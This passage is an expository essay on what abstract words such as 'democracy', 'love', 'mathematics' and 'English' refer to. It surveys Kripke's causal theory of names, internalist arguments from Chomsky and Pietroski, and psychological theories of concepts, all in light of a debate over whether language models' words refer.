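# What Abstract Words Such as "Democracy" and "Mathematics" Refer To, and Whether Language Models Can Use Them with Definite Content

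## The question and the terms it needs

Reference is the relation between a word, or a person using it, and what the word stands for or the person is talking about. Proper names are the clearest case. "Peano" refers to Giuseppe Peano, the Italian mathematician after whom the standard axioms for the natural numbers are named. In principle, we can explain why it refers to him by tracing the word from today's speakers back through their teachers and textbooks, and then through older books, to Peano himself, who taught in Turin. "Democracy" has a similar history. English speakers took it from French, French writers from Latin, and Latin writers from Greek. But it is unclear what this history leads back to, because there was no single object in Athens that people could point at and call democracy, as parents can point at a baby and name it.

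"Love", "mathematics" and "English" raise the same puzzle as "democracy". All four are abstract words, words for something that nobody can perceive as a bounded object the way we perceive a dog or a chair. An abstract word need not stand for what philosophers call an abstract object, which is something outside space and time that cannot cause anything. Many philosophers consider the number five an abstract object, but love seems to happen to particular people on particular days.

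The question took its present form in an exchange about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) asked whether "Peano" in a model's output refers to the mathematician Peano, and argued that the word's history may be enough to make it do so. Baggio and Murphy (2024) replied in *On the referential capacity of language models* that names are a narrow class of words, and that the histories of "democracy", "love", "mathematics" and "English" lead back to concepts, not to things in the world. They point out that if "Peano" in a chatbot's biography of Peano referred to nobody, readers could not call the biography's false statements false. A similar worry applies to a chatbot's statement that Switzerland is a democracy.

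### How a name leads back to its bearer

Both papers start from an account of names that the American philosopher Saul Kripke gave in lectures at Princeton in 1970. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke argued against an older theory, which he traced to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, that a name is short for a description and refers to whoever fits it. On that theory, "Peano" means something like "the man who discovered such-and-such axioms". But the description may fit the wrong man. The only thing many people think they know about Peano is that he discovered the Peano axioms, and Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first and that Peano credited him in a footnote. If the older theory were right, those people would have been talking about Dedekind whenever they said "Peano", but they were plainly talking about Peano.

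On the alternative picture, the causal-historical chain, reference works in steps:

1. Somebody names the thing. A boy is born and his parents call him Richard Feynman. Kripke calls this an initial baptism. Usually the namer has the thing in view, but a description will also do. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier could have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, as the planet that was disturbing the orbits of certain others.
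2. Other people take the name over. The parents talk about the boy to their friends, and the friends talk to others. Each new speaker has to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides that it would suit a pet aardvark has not continued the old chain.
3. Someone at the far end of the chain uses the name, and thereby refers to Feynman. This speaker may know only that he was some physicist or other, and may have forgotten who first mentioned him. What counts is the route by which the name actually arrived, even if the speaker misremembers it.

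Kripke offered this as a better picture than the old one, not as a finished theory. He knew that a causal connection is not enough. A chain may run from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, yet children who use the name are probably not talking about the saint. Names can also change bearers over time, which is hard to explain if reference depends on a single past naming. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, answers that people attach a name to its bearer again each time they meet the bearer and use the name. This helps with "Feynman", but it is hard to say what would count as meeting democracy, perhaps watching an election or sitting in the gallery of a parliament.

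Philosophers dispute how far the account extends. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reference* (2003), current author Eliot Michaelson describes the traditional causal model as covering only names. Kripke and Hilary Putnam extended the same reasoning to words for natural kinds, such as "water" and "elm". Putnam added deference, which means using a word for whatever the community or its experts use it for. A city dweller who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with "elm", because tree experts can tell them apart. These arguments belong to externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Internalists hold that linguistic meaning depends on the speaker's mind, not on relations between words and outside things.

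Baggio and Murphy, who are internalists, accept that every word has a causal history of use. They disagree with externalists about the anchor, which is whatever began that history and is supposed to fix the word's reference. Children learn "democracy" from parents and teachers much as they learn "Feynman". The difficulty is with the original naming, when someone is supposed to have applied the word to something.

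### Three questions that are easy to run together

We can ask three questions about a word's reference. The first is what the word refers to. "Peano", for example, refers to a man. The second is what makes the word refer to him, which is a question in metasemantics, the study of how words come to have the meaning or reference they have. Kripke's answer is that a chain of speakers links the name to the man, and the older theory's answer is that he fits a description associated with the name. The third is what a speaker has in mind. Many speakers who use "Peano" have in mind "the one with the axioms", which fits Dedekind better than Peano. An argument about one of these questions is easily mistaken for an argument about another.

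According to the University of Washington's lecture notes *Kripke*, Kripke accused Frege of this sort of slip because Frege used "sense" for both the meaning of a name and the way its reference is determined. The name "Neptune" shows how the two can differ. Le Verrier's description could settle which planet the name referred to. But "Neptune" does not mean "the planet that disturbs those orbits", because if something had knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, it would not have disturbed those orbits but would still have been Neptune.

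The same distinction applies to "democracy". A philosopher who holds that the word depends on a concept could mean that the word refers to the concept itself, so that talk about democracy is about something in people's minds. Or the philosopher could mean that the concept determines what the word refers to, which is a form of government, with ballot boxes and buildings. This second claim is much weaker, because it allows the referent to lie entirely outside anyone's head.

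A speaker can use a word to talk about something the word does not refer to. Two men see somebody in the distance and take him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." The man with the rake is in fact Smith. Kripke grants that in some sense the two are referring to Smith, but "Jones" as they use it is still a name of Jones. Jones is the semantic referent, the person the name refers to in the language. Smith is the speaker's referent, the person they are trying to talk about on this occasion. The same can happen with whole sentences. The University of Notre Dame's *Kripke on Donnellan*, a set of lecture notes on a later paper of Kripke's, gives the example of a burglar who says that the cops are around the corner. The words mean that the police are nearby, but the burglar means that it is time to go. Similarly, a voter who says "democracy has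 failed us" may have one particular government in mind, but the English word does not become a name for that government.

Philosophers disagree about whether reference by words or reference by people comes first. According to Michaelson in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists think people can use words to refer because the words already do. Others think that people refer, and that words refer only in a derivative sense. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself does. Baggio and Murphy endorse the slogan, which goes back to P. F. Strawson, that people refer and words do not. So part of the disagreement is about which relation is worth asking about.

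### Two uses of "concept"

In cognitive science, a concept is normally a mental representation in one person's head, which that person uses to think about a category such as dogs or debts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares concepts to words on a page. A concept in this sense is a physical thing that carries content, and one concept can cause the next in a train of thought. Two people thinking about democracy each have their own concept of it, and either concept can change without the other.

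Many philosophers also use "concept" for the content that both people are thinking, an abstract thing that belongs to neither of them. They model it on Frege's notion of sense, which is a way of presenting something. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man, but they have different senses, because someone can learn something from being told that Orwell is Blair but not from being told that Orwell is Orwell. Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence describe both uses of the word in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), along with the view that a concept is an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from other things.

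The choice between the abstract and mental uses of "concept" is more than a choice of labels. Christopher Peacocke, who defends the abstract use, argues that different people may represent the same concept differently, and that there may be concepts no human being will ever acquire. That would be odd if concepts were items in human heads. Defenders of the mental use reply by distinguishing a type from its tokens, which are its individual instances. Just as "chair" is one word that many people say, the concept of democracy could be one type of representation with a token in each head, and a concept that nobody ever acquires would be a type without tokens. This reply works only if something determines whether two people's representations belong to the same type, and for "democracy" it is far from obvious that anything does. Defenders of the abstract use have to explain how a mind can have access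 to a sense, since senses have no causes or effects. Saying that people "grasp" a sense doesn't explain this, because "grasp" is a metaphor.

The claim that "democracy" leads back to a concept therefore has two possible meanings. If concepts are items in people's heads, the word leads back to a separate item for each speaker, and much depends on how alike those items are. Two people who argue over whether a country is a democracy might have different concepts and be talking past each other. If concepts are abstract contents, many people can share the same one. But then it is hard to see how a chain of causes could end in a concept, and the claim becomes more like the view that abstract words refer to abstract objects. Baggio and Murphy use "concept" in the mental sense, because their concepts organise information from bodily states, actions and basic knowledge, which something in a head would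 do. Below, "concept" has that sense too, except where a philosopher intends the other.

### Determinate content, and words learned from text

A word has determinate content when there is a fact about what it covers and what it does not. It lacks such content when several interpretations fit equally well and nothing decides between them. An example from the philosopher David Kaplan shows how this can happen. A speaker has a picture of Rudolf Carnap on the wall behind his desk. Somebody swaps it for a picture of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice-president. Without looking round, the speaker points over his shoulder and says, "That is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century." Kaplan thought that "that" referred to the picture on the wall, which makes the remark false. At least one philosopher thinks it referred to the picture the speaker meant. Mario Gómez-Torrente,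 whose view Michaelson reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that reference is indeterminate in such cases.

Indeterminacy can be milder. When someone points at a cloud, everyone knows which cloud is meant, but neither the gesture nor the words settle whether a particular droplet at the edge is part of it. Indeterminacy also differs from ignorance. The city dweller cannot say which trees "elm" covers, but experts can, and the word may still be definite when the city dweller uses it. Indeterminacy and ignorance are harder to tell apart with "democracy". Suppose a state holds elections every four years and jails the leading opposition candidates beforehand. Perhaps "democracy" does not cover this state, and anyone who applies the word to it is mistaken. Or perhaps the word leaves the case open. Disagreement about the case is compatible with both possibilities.

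Language models complicate the question further because they learn such words mostly from text. A program first divides a very large collection of writing into tokens, which are often fragments of words (the one for GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness"). The model then predicts each next token from those before it, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens a little more likely. What the model learns about the word "democracy" therefore reflects which words tend to appear near it, such as "elections" and "parliament". Developers usually then train the model further to answer people. Mandelkern and Linzen remark that a model's text comes from many communities of speakers, which might make the reference of its words more indeterminate than the reference of one person's words, although people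 also belong to more than one community.

### Four positions on abstract words

Internalists such as Baggio and Murphy hold that abstract words trace back to concepts in people's minds. Realists about social kinds, the categories that exist because of human practices, hold that "democracy" refers to something in the world, as "money" does. Platonists hold that at least some abstract words refer to abstract objects. Inferentialists hold that a word gets its meaning from how people use it, above all from the pattern of inferences it takes part in (its inferential role), such as the step from "X is a democracy" to "X holds elections".

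Inferentialism tries to explain what makes a word mean what it does, so it does not have to exclude the other three. Michael Devitt combines inference with reference in *Reference* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), where he says that the role of "and" in reasoning helps to explain why it denotes one logical operation and not another.

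## The case that abstract words trace back to concepts

Baggio and Murphy trace "democracy", "love", "mathematics" and "English" back to concepts but give no argument of their own for doing so. They cite arguments by others, mainly the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Paul Pietroski, and most of these arguments concern concrete words such as "book", "window" and "water".

Chomsky is perhaps the best-known internalist, according to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). He holds that each speaker has a private language tightly constrained by inborn rules, and that the meanings of public words are a by-product of the meanings in these private languages.

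### One word, several kinds of thing

Chomsky's most famous example is "London". Someone can complain that London is so unhappy, ugly and polluted that the government should destroy it and rebuild it a hundred miles away. The people are unhappy, the buildings are ugly and the air is polluted. The rebuilt city would still be London, even with new buildings on different ground. *Meaning and Reference* (Stainton 2006), a survey of arguments in Chomsky's spirit, reports his conclusion that no object in the world could have all these properties. Chomsky means that people use the word to talk about the world from several points of view and that no single object fits all of them, not that London is a fiction.

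The most explicit version of the argument comes from Collins, in *The Copredication Argument*. Copredication happens when two predicates share one noun but need different readings of it, as in "Bill memorised and then burnt the book". Bill memorised a text and burnt a wad of paper. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Many nouns have several related senses. "Book" can mean a text or a physical copy.
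2. These are not two words that happen to sound alike. "Bank" really is two words, one for riversides and one for lenders, and a sentence about a bank that was slippery after the rain and cut its mortgage rate sounds like a joke. The sentence about Bill does not.
3. The senses apply to different kinds of thing, which people count differently. If a library has three copies of Kant's first *Critique*, Bill can memorise every book in it by learning the *Critique* once, but to burn every book he has to burn all three copies.
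4. So no one thing outside the head is what "book" contributes to the truth of every sentence it appears in.

Collins concludes that such nouns have no fixed external referent, but not that books don't exist or that nobody can refer to them.

In *Semantic Internalism*, Pietroski argues that "France" does not name one object. If it did, "France is hexagonal" and "France is a republic" would together imply that there is a hexagonal republic. In symbols, H(f) and R(f) would give ∃x[H(x) & R(x)]. Pietroski denies that the English argument is valid. He finds "France is a hexagonal republic" odd, whereas "France is hexagonal, and it is a republic" sounds fine, as if "it" lets the hearer switch to another way of thinking about France.

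This is the weakest of the examples, because a sentence can be odd and still true. *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu 2025), a review of the debate, describes a reply by David Liebesman and Ofra Magidor that fits it well. They argue that many properties are versatile, meaning that very different objects can have the same property in different ways. A car is scratched if one of its doors is scratched. Similarly, a country could be hexagonal by having hexagonal territory, which would make France a hexagonal republic. The library example is harder for them to explain. On their view "book" refers on each occasion either to physical books or to texts, but the sentence about Bill seems to need one count for "memorised" and another for "burnt".

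Other externalists answer that a book is a composite object with a physical part and an informational part. Liu notes that it is hard to say how to count such objects. Peter Ludlow and Emma Borg object that the argument sets the standard for real things too high, because many real things have boundaries that depend on human interests. Collins accepts this but thinks it misses his point, which is that London's area, population and buildings each have their own conditions for staying the same London, and these conditions conflict.

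Collins also says the argument would fail if some kind of word always referred to a single thing with very different aspects. He considers names of people as a candidate. "Peano was short-sighted and proved theorems" ascribes a bodily property and an intellectual one to what seems to be one man. If that is right, an externalist can ask why "London" could not also refer to one thing with very different aspects.

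Baggio and Murphy add a case about events. Suppose John and James are hunting each other. John chases athletically but without skill, while James chases skilfully but is no athlete. If there is only one event, it is both skilful and unskilful, which is impossible. They infer that the contradiction comes from human cognition rather than the world, and ask what "skilful" could trace back to. But an externalist can say that there were two chases in the same place, one by John and one by James. Pietroski (2020), in *Précis of Conjoining Meanings*, gives a similar example of two chipmunks running round a tree and thinks such replies rest on tendentious claims about events. Still, accepting two chases does not seem to be a large assumption, so this case is less persuasive than the library example.

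The argument from several senses carries over easily to abstract words. One of Collins's examples is "Germany is a central European democracy", where Germany is both a region and a political order. "Mathematics" can mean a body of truths, a human activity or a school subject. "Love" can mean a feeling or the person one feels it for. But "book" and "London" also have several senses, so the argument, if it works, applies to most nouns and cannot show that abstract words differ from concrete ones.

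### Meanings as recipes

An externalist might concede that "window" has no single referent and say that the context supplies one each time. Pietroski's main argument in *One Word, Many Concepts* (2023) is against this reply. In his example, Click and Clack are building a cottage. They cut a hole in the wall, buy a framed pane of glass and fit it into the hole. English speakers call both the hole and the pane a window. Click and Clack disagree about which was nicer. A friend hears about the quarrel but does not know who preferred what. The friend always sides with Click, and so says, "The window that Click preferred was nicer than the one that Clack preferred."

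The friend has made a real claim, because if it is true, Clack is wrong. Yet the friend did not use "window" to mean either the hole or the pane. So a speaker can sometimes use the word successfully when nothing selects a sense for it. Saying that "window" covers both holes and panes, as "dog" covers poodles and terriers, does not help. It would imply that there are two windows in the room before Click and Clack fit the pane, while it lies on the floor near the hole, and that seems wrong.

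Pietroski proposes instead that a word's meaning is an instruction. Each word has something like an address in memory, where several related concepts may be stored. The meaning of "book" is an instruction to fetch a concept from the "book" address, and more than one concept may satisfy it. He compares this to the recipe for a Negroni, which calls for equal parts Campari, gin and red vermouth but leaves the choice of gin to the bartender. The friend who sides with Click is like someone who recommends a Negroni without knowing which gin the bar has.

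In Pietroski's account, a phrase is an instruction to fetch concepts and combine them. For "green bottle", the mind fetches one concept with "green" and another with "bottle", then conjoins them to form a concept of things that are both green and bottles. "In a bottle" needs a different operation, because the concept fetched with "in" is of a relation between two things. Combining it with the concept of bottles gives a concept of whatever stands in that relation to some bottle. Pietroski thinks a few simple operations like these are enough for a wide range of constructions.

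On this account, a speaker's address for "democracy" might hold a concept of countries with competitive elections, another of a form of government, and perhaps a third of any fair way for a group to decide things. "Greece is a democracy" and "there is no democracy in this office" would use different ones. Pietroski imagines a speaker who uses the word for a concept just acquired from a radical political theorist or an annoying uncle, and who drops that concept when the conversation ends. The word's meaning stays the same throughout, just as a cocktail recipe stays the same when the bar gets a new bottle. He finds it implausible that "democracy" has an extension, the set of things a word is true of. But he makes the same claim about "think", "blue", "sky" and "truth", and gives no separate argument for "democracy".

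Much of the evidence for the view that meanings are in the head comes from sentences, not single words. "Darcy is eager to please" can only mean that Darcy does the pleasing, and "Darcy is easy to please" can only mean that other people please Darcy. "The woman saw the boy walking towards the railway station" can mean that she was walking, that she saw a boy who was walking, or that she watched him walk. "This is the railway station that the woman saw the boy walking towards" can only mean that she watched him walk. Speakers know this though hardly anyone is taught it, and nothing about boys or stations explains it. Chomsky and Pietroski explain it by a procedure in each speaker's mind that pairs pronunciations with meanings. Chomsky calls the procedure an I-language, where "I" stands for internal, individual and intensional. ("Intensional" means that the procedure itself matters, not just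 its results.) This is good evidence about how word meanings combine, but it is much weaker evidence about single nouns. An externalist could accept all of it and still hold that "water" refers to water.

Internalists therefore dispute the case of "water" directly. Putnam held that the word applies only to H₂O, allowing for some impurities. Chomsky replied that a cup of tap water with a tea bag dipped in it is tea, while chemically identical liquid from a tap is water if the reservoir contains tea as a purifier. Pietroski notes that tea is 99.7 percent H₂O and Diet Coke 99.54 percent, whereas the water from his own well is about 99.4 percent and seawater about 96.5. So what people ordinarily call water depends partly on where it comes from and what it is for. Pietroski grants that people can also use "water" to express a chemical concept, and that Putnam's verdict is right in some contexts,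 but he denies that this use shows what the word itself refers to.

If words do not refer, something else has to explain how people talk about the world. Internalists take their answer from P. F. Strawson's 1950 paper "On Referring". Someone who said "the king of France is wise" in the reign of Louis XIV and someone who said it in the reign of Louis XV were talking about different men. Strawson concluded that the phrase "the king of France" does not itself refer to anyone, and that a speaker refers by using it on a particular occasion. Similarly, Pietroski counts particular assertions as true or false, but not the sentences people use to make them.

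### The example of "English"

Internalists make their most detailed case about the word "English", because they study languages. Chomsky objects that the ordinary names of languages do not follow any division that linguists can find. People call Mandarin and Cantonese dialects of Chinese, although their speakers cannot understand each other. They call Swedish and Danish two languages, although these are far more alike. These divisions are based on maps, oceans and political institutions. Names of dialects have the same problem, since "Canadian English" covers large differences between city and country, and between east and west.

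Stainton applies this to words. A speaker in Bombay stresses the third syllable of "photographer", a speaker in Toronto stresses the second, and a speaker in Buenos Aires says *fotógrafo*. We would ordinarily count two words here, one English and one Spanish. But all three pronunciations differ, and the first two are the same word only because both are English, which is the notion we are trying to define. Defining English as whatever a certain community speaks is circular if the only thing that unites the community is that its members speak English. What counts as an English word also depends on norms, since "runned" isn't one even though nearly all English-speaking children say it, while "peavey" is one because it is in the dictionary, though hardly anyone knows it.

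Pietroski holds that a child in Brooklyn and a child in Glasgow acquire different procedures. They may attach different meanings to "robin" and "solicitor" and use different words, such as "lift" and "elevator", for the same thing. On his view, "English", like "Germanic", is a label for a family of languages with vague boundaries, and there is no communal Ideal English that every speaker acquires and nobody quite masters.

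Defenders of public languages have two well-known answers. Jerrold Katz held that a language is an abstract object, like a number. On his view, a speaker's knowledge of English is in the head, but English itself is no more in the head than arithmetic is. David Lewis also took a language to be abstract, a function that pairs strings of sounds or marks with meanings, but he tied it to social facts. On his account, many such languages exist, and a population speaks the one in which its members have a convention of being truthful and of trusting one another to be truthful.

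Pietroski's first objection to Lewis is that a set of pairs leaves out the procedure a child acquires. Adding one to a number gives the same result as subtracting one, then doubling, adding four and halving. The two procedures yield the same set of pairs, yet a mind might be able to carry out only one of them. His second objection is that people can communicate without following a public norm. Dora and Dick both say "gasket" for flanges and "flange" for gaskets, so when Dora tells Dick that there is a gasket on the shelf, he understands that she means a flange. Pietroski grants that if Dora says it to a stranger, she has said that there is a gasket on the shelf, and the stranger may be right to correct her. This concedes part of Lewis's view, since only a public norm could make her remark to the stranger a remark about gaskets.

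The harder problem for both Katz and Lewis is to say which abstract language English is. If people speak differently in Brooklyn and Glasgow, each place has its own function from strings to meanings, and so does every speaker with an unusual vocabulary. Katz's languages are also timeless, so he has to describe the loss of most English case endings as a population moving from one abstract language to another.

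Still, none of this shows that "English" refers to nothing. Stainton notes that by Chomsky's standard, corporations, songs, countries and hairstyles would not exist either. He finds something importantly right in the reply that real things can have vague boundaries and depend on norms. A Chomskian can accept this reply and fall back on the narrower claim that no natural science of language could study such things. Pietroski himself allows that there may be "social abstracta" that deserve to be called languages.

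So even on an internalist account, English could be a family of procedures in millions of heads. The word "English" would then refer to something mental, but not to a concept. A speaker's I-language generates sentences, while a person's concept of English is what they use to think about the language, and someone who knows no English can have one.

### Three claims in one slogan

The slogan that abstract words trace back to concepts can express any of these claims:

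- **Words such as "democracy" refer to concepts.** Someone who says "democracy" is talking about a mental representation.
- **The histories of these words end in concepts.** When people first used "democracy", what they attached the word to, or relied on to fix its reference, was a concept.
- **These words do not refer at all.** People refer, and words give them the means.

Chomsky and Pietroski hold that words in general do not refer. The introduction to Pietroski's *Concepts, Meanings and Truth* ends with the remark that "our words are not true of things we talk about." Neither of them says that "democracy" refers to a concept. For Pietroski, a word's meaning is an instruction to fetch a concept, not the concept itself. Nor does he need to say that the histories of words end in concepts. He agrees with Kripke that causal contact with whales or stars helps explain how people with very different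 beliefs can think about the same things, but he applies this to some of the concepts people express, not to the nouns. Collins makes the weaker claim that nouns like "book" have no single referent that they contribute to every sentence.

Baggio and Murphy first claim that the history of the word "democracy" leads back to a concept, while the history of "Peano" leads back to a man. In the next section, they say that asking whether a word refers to something relies on an invalid notion of reference, and they endorse Strawson's slogan that referring is something people do with words. On that view, "lion" refers to nothing by itself, though people can use "that lion" to refer to a lion. "Peano" doesn't refer by itself either, so the contrast that made "democracy" interesting disappears.

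Some of their wording also suggests that words refer to concepts, as when they write of what words denote in a speaker's "conceptual or (core) knowledge spaces". But they mostly describe words as instructions to other systems in the brain, and a footnote distinguishes this from the idea that words refer to those systems. Read charitably, they argue in two stages. They first grant that the externalist account works for names and show that it fails for other words, and then they withdraw the concession about names. On that reading, the claim that a word's history leads back to a concept belongs to the first stage, and their considered view is that words do not refer. They also hold that the speaker's mental states determine how a word refers, but this is a claim about what fixes reference and does not imply that words refer to concepts.

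### Mill's sun and Frege's number two

The claim that abstract words refer to concepts faces a long-standing objection. Thomas Hobbes said that names are signs of our conceptions, not of things. John Stuart Mill replied in *A System of Logic* (1843) that when he says the sun is the cause of day, he means that the sun itself causes daylight, not that his idea of the sun causes his idea of day. "Sun" names the sun, even though nobody could use the word without having some idea of the sun.

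Abstract words pass the same test. "Democracy began in Athens" is a statement about how a city governed itself. If "democracy" referred to the speaker's concept, the statement would be false, because the speaker probably acquired that concept in a classroom. Nor does the word refer to a type of concept that many people share. Democracy ended in Athens in 322 BC, when the Macedonians imposed a property qualification on citizenship, but the concept did not end, because Athenians who had lost their democracy could still think about it and want it back. Love is a state of mind, but the concept of love is a different one. People can have the concept without loving anyone, and small children presumably love their parents before they have the concept.

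Gottlob Frege made the corresponding point about mathematics in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). If the number two were an idea, each person would have their own, so there would be millions of twos, and each generation would add more. Very large numbers might not exist, because perhaps nobody has ever thought of them. Two also can't be a single type of idea with many instances, because two is even and prime, and a type of mental representation is neither.

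Internalists can accept all of this, because on their account people use concepts to think about other things. In *Words do not refer to reality*, Pietroski follows a long tradition in giving each concept an application condition, such as being an apple, and the concept applies to exactly the things that meet it. So when someone says that Athens was a democracy, the word "democracy" calls up a concept, but the claim is about Athens. Pietroski also says that his internalism about the meanings of words is compatible with externalism about the contents of concepts. Mill's and Frege's arguments therefore refute the claim that abstract words refer to concepts, but not Chomsky's and Pietroski's views.

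The claim that the histories end in concepts is true only in a weak sense. The Greeks who first spoke of *dēmokratia* must have had some way of thinking about it, since a crowd on a hill could equally have prompted a word for crowds or for hills. But parents naming a baby also have to think of it as a person, and Le Verrier could have named Neptune when he had only a description in mind. Nobody concludes from this that "Neptune" leads back to a thought instead of a planet. To show that "democracy" is different, Baggio and Murphy would need to show that the Greeks had only a concept to attach the word to, and that the assemblies and the rules for choosing officials were not enough. The argument from several senses doesn't show this, because it also applies to "book", and there were books to attach that word to.

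The claim that words do not refer holds up best, but it is not specific to abstract words, and it allows that people who use "democracy" refer to something in the world. What they refer to may still be unsettled. In *Concepts, Meanings and Truth*, Pietroski argues that a concept fetched by a word may need sharpening before anyone can use it to think something true or false. On his account, a speaker who applies "democracy" to the state that jails the leading opposition candidates before its elections may not yet have said anything true or false. That depends on whether the speaker's concept already settles how to classify a state that jails candidates.

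## What the concepts of love and democracy contain

What a concept of democracy contains determines whether it covers a state that jails the leading opposition candidates. Baggio and Murphy say that concepts organise information from bodily states, actions and basic knowledge. They do not say which information the concepts of love and democracy contain, and psychologists and philosophers have given conflicting answers.

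Part of the conflict is over what it means for a concept to "contain" something. When people hear "love", they may think of a kiss, a parent or a wedding. These thoughts could be parts of the concept, so that a person who lacked them would have a different concept or none at all. Or they could be information stored with the concept, which a person could lose and still have the same concept.

### Symbols, prototypes and theories

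In *Concepts* (1998), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that most concepts expressed by single words have no parts. In his view, the concept of democracy is one symbol in an inner code, the language of thought, and it is about democracies because of a law-like causal connection between democracies and the symbol. Someone can have the concept without holding any particular belief about democracies. Such symbols are amodal, which means that they do not have the format of any sense, such as sight or hearing. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (Friedrich, Fischer and Raab, 2025) points out that words are amodal too, since the word "lamp" doesn't look like a lamp.

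On Fodor's account, a monarchist and a republican can have the same concept of democracy while disagreeing about nearly everything to do with it. But states with rigged elections also make many people think "democracy", and Fodor had to explain why those people are mistaken, rather than having a mental symbol that also covers rigged states. His answer was that the mistakes depend on the correct uses. Rigged states would not trigger the symbol if real democracies did not, but real democracies would still trigger it if rigged states did not. This is hard to check for democracy, because people cannot perceive democracies directly and recognise them only by reading and reasoning.

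Many psychologists think that a concept is a prototype, a summary of typical features, some of which count more than others. The features of democracy might include elections, a parliament and a free press. A state with all of them is a clear case, and people become less confident as features go missing, so the state that jails candidates is a borderline case. Fodor objected that prototypes do not combine the way concepts do. A goldfish is a typical pet fish, but it is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, so nobody could work out the prototype of a pet fish from the prototypes of a pet and a fish.

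Other psychologists think that a concept is more like a small theory, a set of beliefs that explain why the features go together. Someone who believes that elections exist to let people remove their rulers has a reason to say that the state that jails candidates is not a democracy, even if it holds regular elections. The theory view gives the most definite answers about which cases a concept covers, but people agree on those answers only to the extent that they share the theory.

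### Concepts built from experience

Researchers in grounded cognition think that amodal symbols have no meaning unless something connects them to experience. The best-known account of this connection is Lawrence Barsalou's theory of perceptual symbol systems. When people meet instances of a category, the brain stores fragments of what they saw, did and felt, and it partly re-enacts those states when they later think about the category. Barsalou argues that the concept of truth comes from the experience of a successful match, as when someone hears that there is a cup on the table, imagines the scene, then looks and notices that the two match.

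On this account, "love" might call up two people kissing and "justice" a courtroom. Some evidence supports this account. *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts* (Reinboth and Farkaš, 2022) describes a study in which people listed features for 18 abstract and 18 concrete words. They listed more features of the things themselves for the concrete words and more subjective experiences for the abstract ones.

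Utsumi (2022), in *A test of indirect grounding of abstract concepts using multimodal distributional semantics*, gives two reasons to doubt that re-enactment is enough. First, pictures of a kiss, a wedding and a couple on a date would convey only part of what love is, and democracy would be even harder to convey in pictures. Second, parents often say "dog" when a dog is in view, but children seldom hear "democracy" while somebody is casting a vote.

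George Lakoff and Mark Johnson proposed that people understand abstract things through metaphors from bodily life. For example, couples say that their relationship is at a crossroads or going nowhere. Lakoff and Johnson take such phrases to show that people think of love as a journey, with the lovers as travellers and their difficulties as obstacles, and use what they know about journeys to reason about love. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), Lakoff and Rafael Núñez applied this idea to mathematics. They argue that people understand adding as putting two piles of objects together. A pile can't naturally represent a negative number, so people also think of numbers as places along a path, with the negative numbers behind the starting point. On their account, the concept of infinity comes from imagining that an endless process has a final result.

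But the metaphor of love as a journey does not cover everything about journeys, such as buying tickets, so a person needs some idea of love already to know which parts carry over. Even Fuchs (2026), who defends a bodily account of thought in *The experiential basis of concepts*, accepts that metaphor cannot fully explain abstract concepts. Experiments show that a given metaphor does not always call up the same bodily associations. Fuchs explains the rest through social interaction, in which people work out meanings together.

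Other accounts give emotion the main role. Borghi (2020), in *A Future of Words*, describes the proposal that abstract words evoke more feeling than concrete ones. Emotion words are the first words without a concrete referent that children learn, and they may help children learn other abstract words. Some researchers also stress interoception, which is sensing the body's inner state, such as hunger, warmth or a racing heart. These accounts fit love and shame well but democracy much less well, since a voter who feels proud at the polling station and one who feels bored seem to have the same concept of democracy.

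### Words as social tools, and mixed accounts

Borghi's own view is that words are social tools. Dogs look alike, so a child can learn a good deal about them by looking. Instances of freedom have little visible in common, so learners have to rely much more on what other people say. Borghi thinks this way of learning affects the concept, so that people use inner speech to think about abstract things and turn to others when they are unsure what a word means. *Effects of social experience on abstract concepts in semantic priming* (Yao, Chai and colleagues, 2022) mentions an experiment in which people guessing a concept needed more hints from their partners when it was abstract. According to *From Affordances to Abstract Words* (Mazzuca, Fini and colleagues, 2021), abstract concepts also activate the mouth more than concrete ones do, which would make sense if people talk to themselves, or prepare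 to ask someone, when they think about abstract concepts.

This comes close to Putnam's claim that other people's knowledge helps determine what "elm" refers to. Borghi adds the psychological claim that the habit of relying on others shapes how the mind represents freedom or democracy. Someone could accept either claim without the other.

Hybrid views, which combine several of these ideas, are now the most widely accepted, according to Friedrich and colleagues. An early example was Allan Paivio's dual coding theory, in which the mind stores concrete words both verbally and as images, but abstract words only verbally. That would explain why people remember "apple" better than "justice". In a later version from Barsalou's group, a word first calls up other words, and re-enactment follows if the task needs deeper understanding. Deciding whether "love" is a real word may not involve re-enactment.

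Other hybrid accounts add a modality-free store, or semantic hub. Separate brain systems handle how a dog looks, how it sounds and how one strokes it, and the hub connects them, so that the bark, the fur and the word "dog" all lead to the same concept. Supporters point to semantic dementia, in which damage to the front of the temporal lobes gradually destroys knowledge of things, whichever sense people use to identify them. A hub could also link elections, laws and votes without any picture of democracy as a whole. It remains unclear whether the hub's contents get their meaning from the senses or have meaning of their own, as Fodor's symbols are supposed to.

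### Core knowledge and numbers

Baggio and Murphy's "basic knowledge" probably draws on the work of the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. She holds that infants start with a few separate systems of core knowledge for objects, agents and their goals, number, and the layout of places. The evidence comes from infants looking longer at events that surprise them. At six months, for instance, they can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12.

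Such a system gives only approximate numbers. A second one keeps track of individual objects, but only up to three or so. Neither contains an exact seven. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Susan Carey explains the step to exact numbers as follows:

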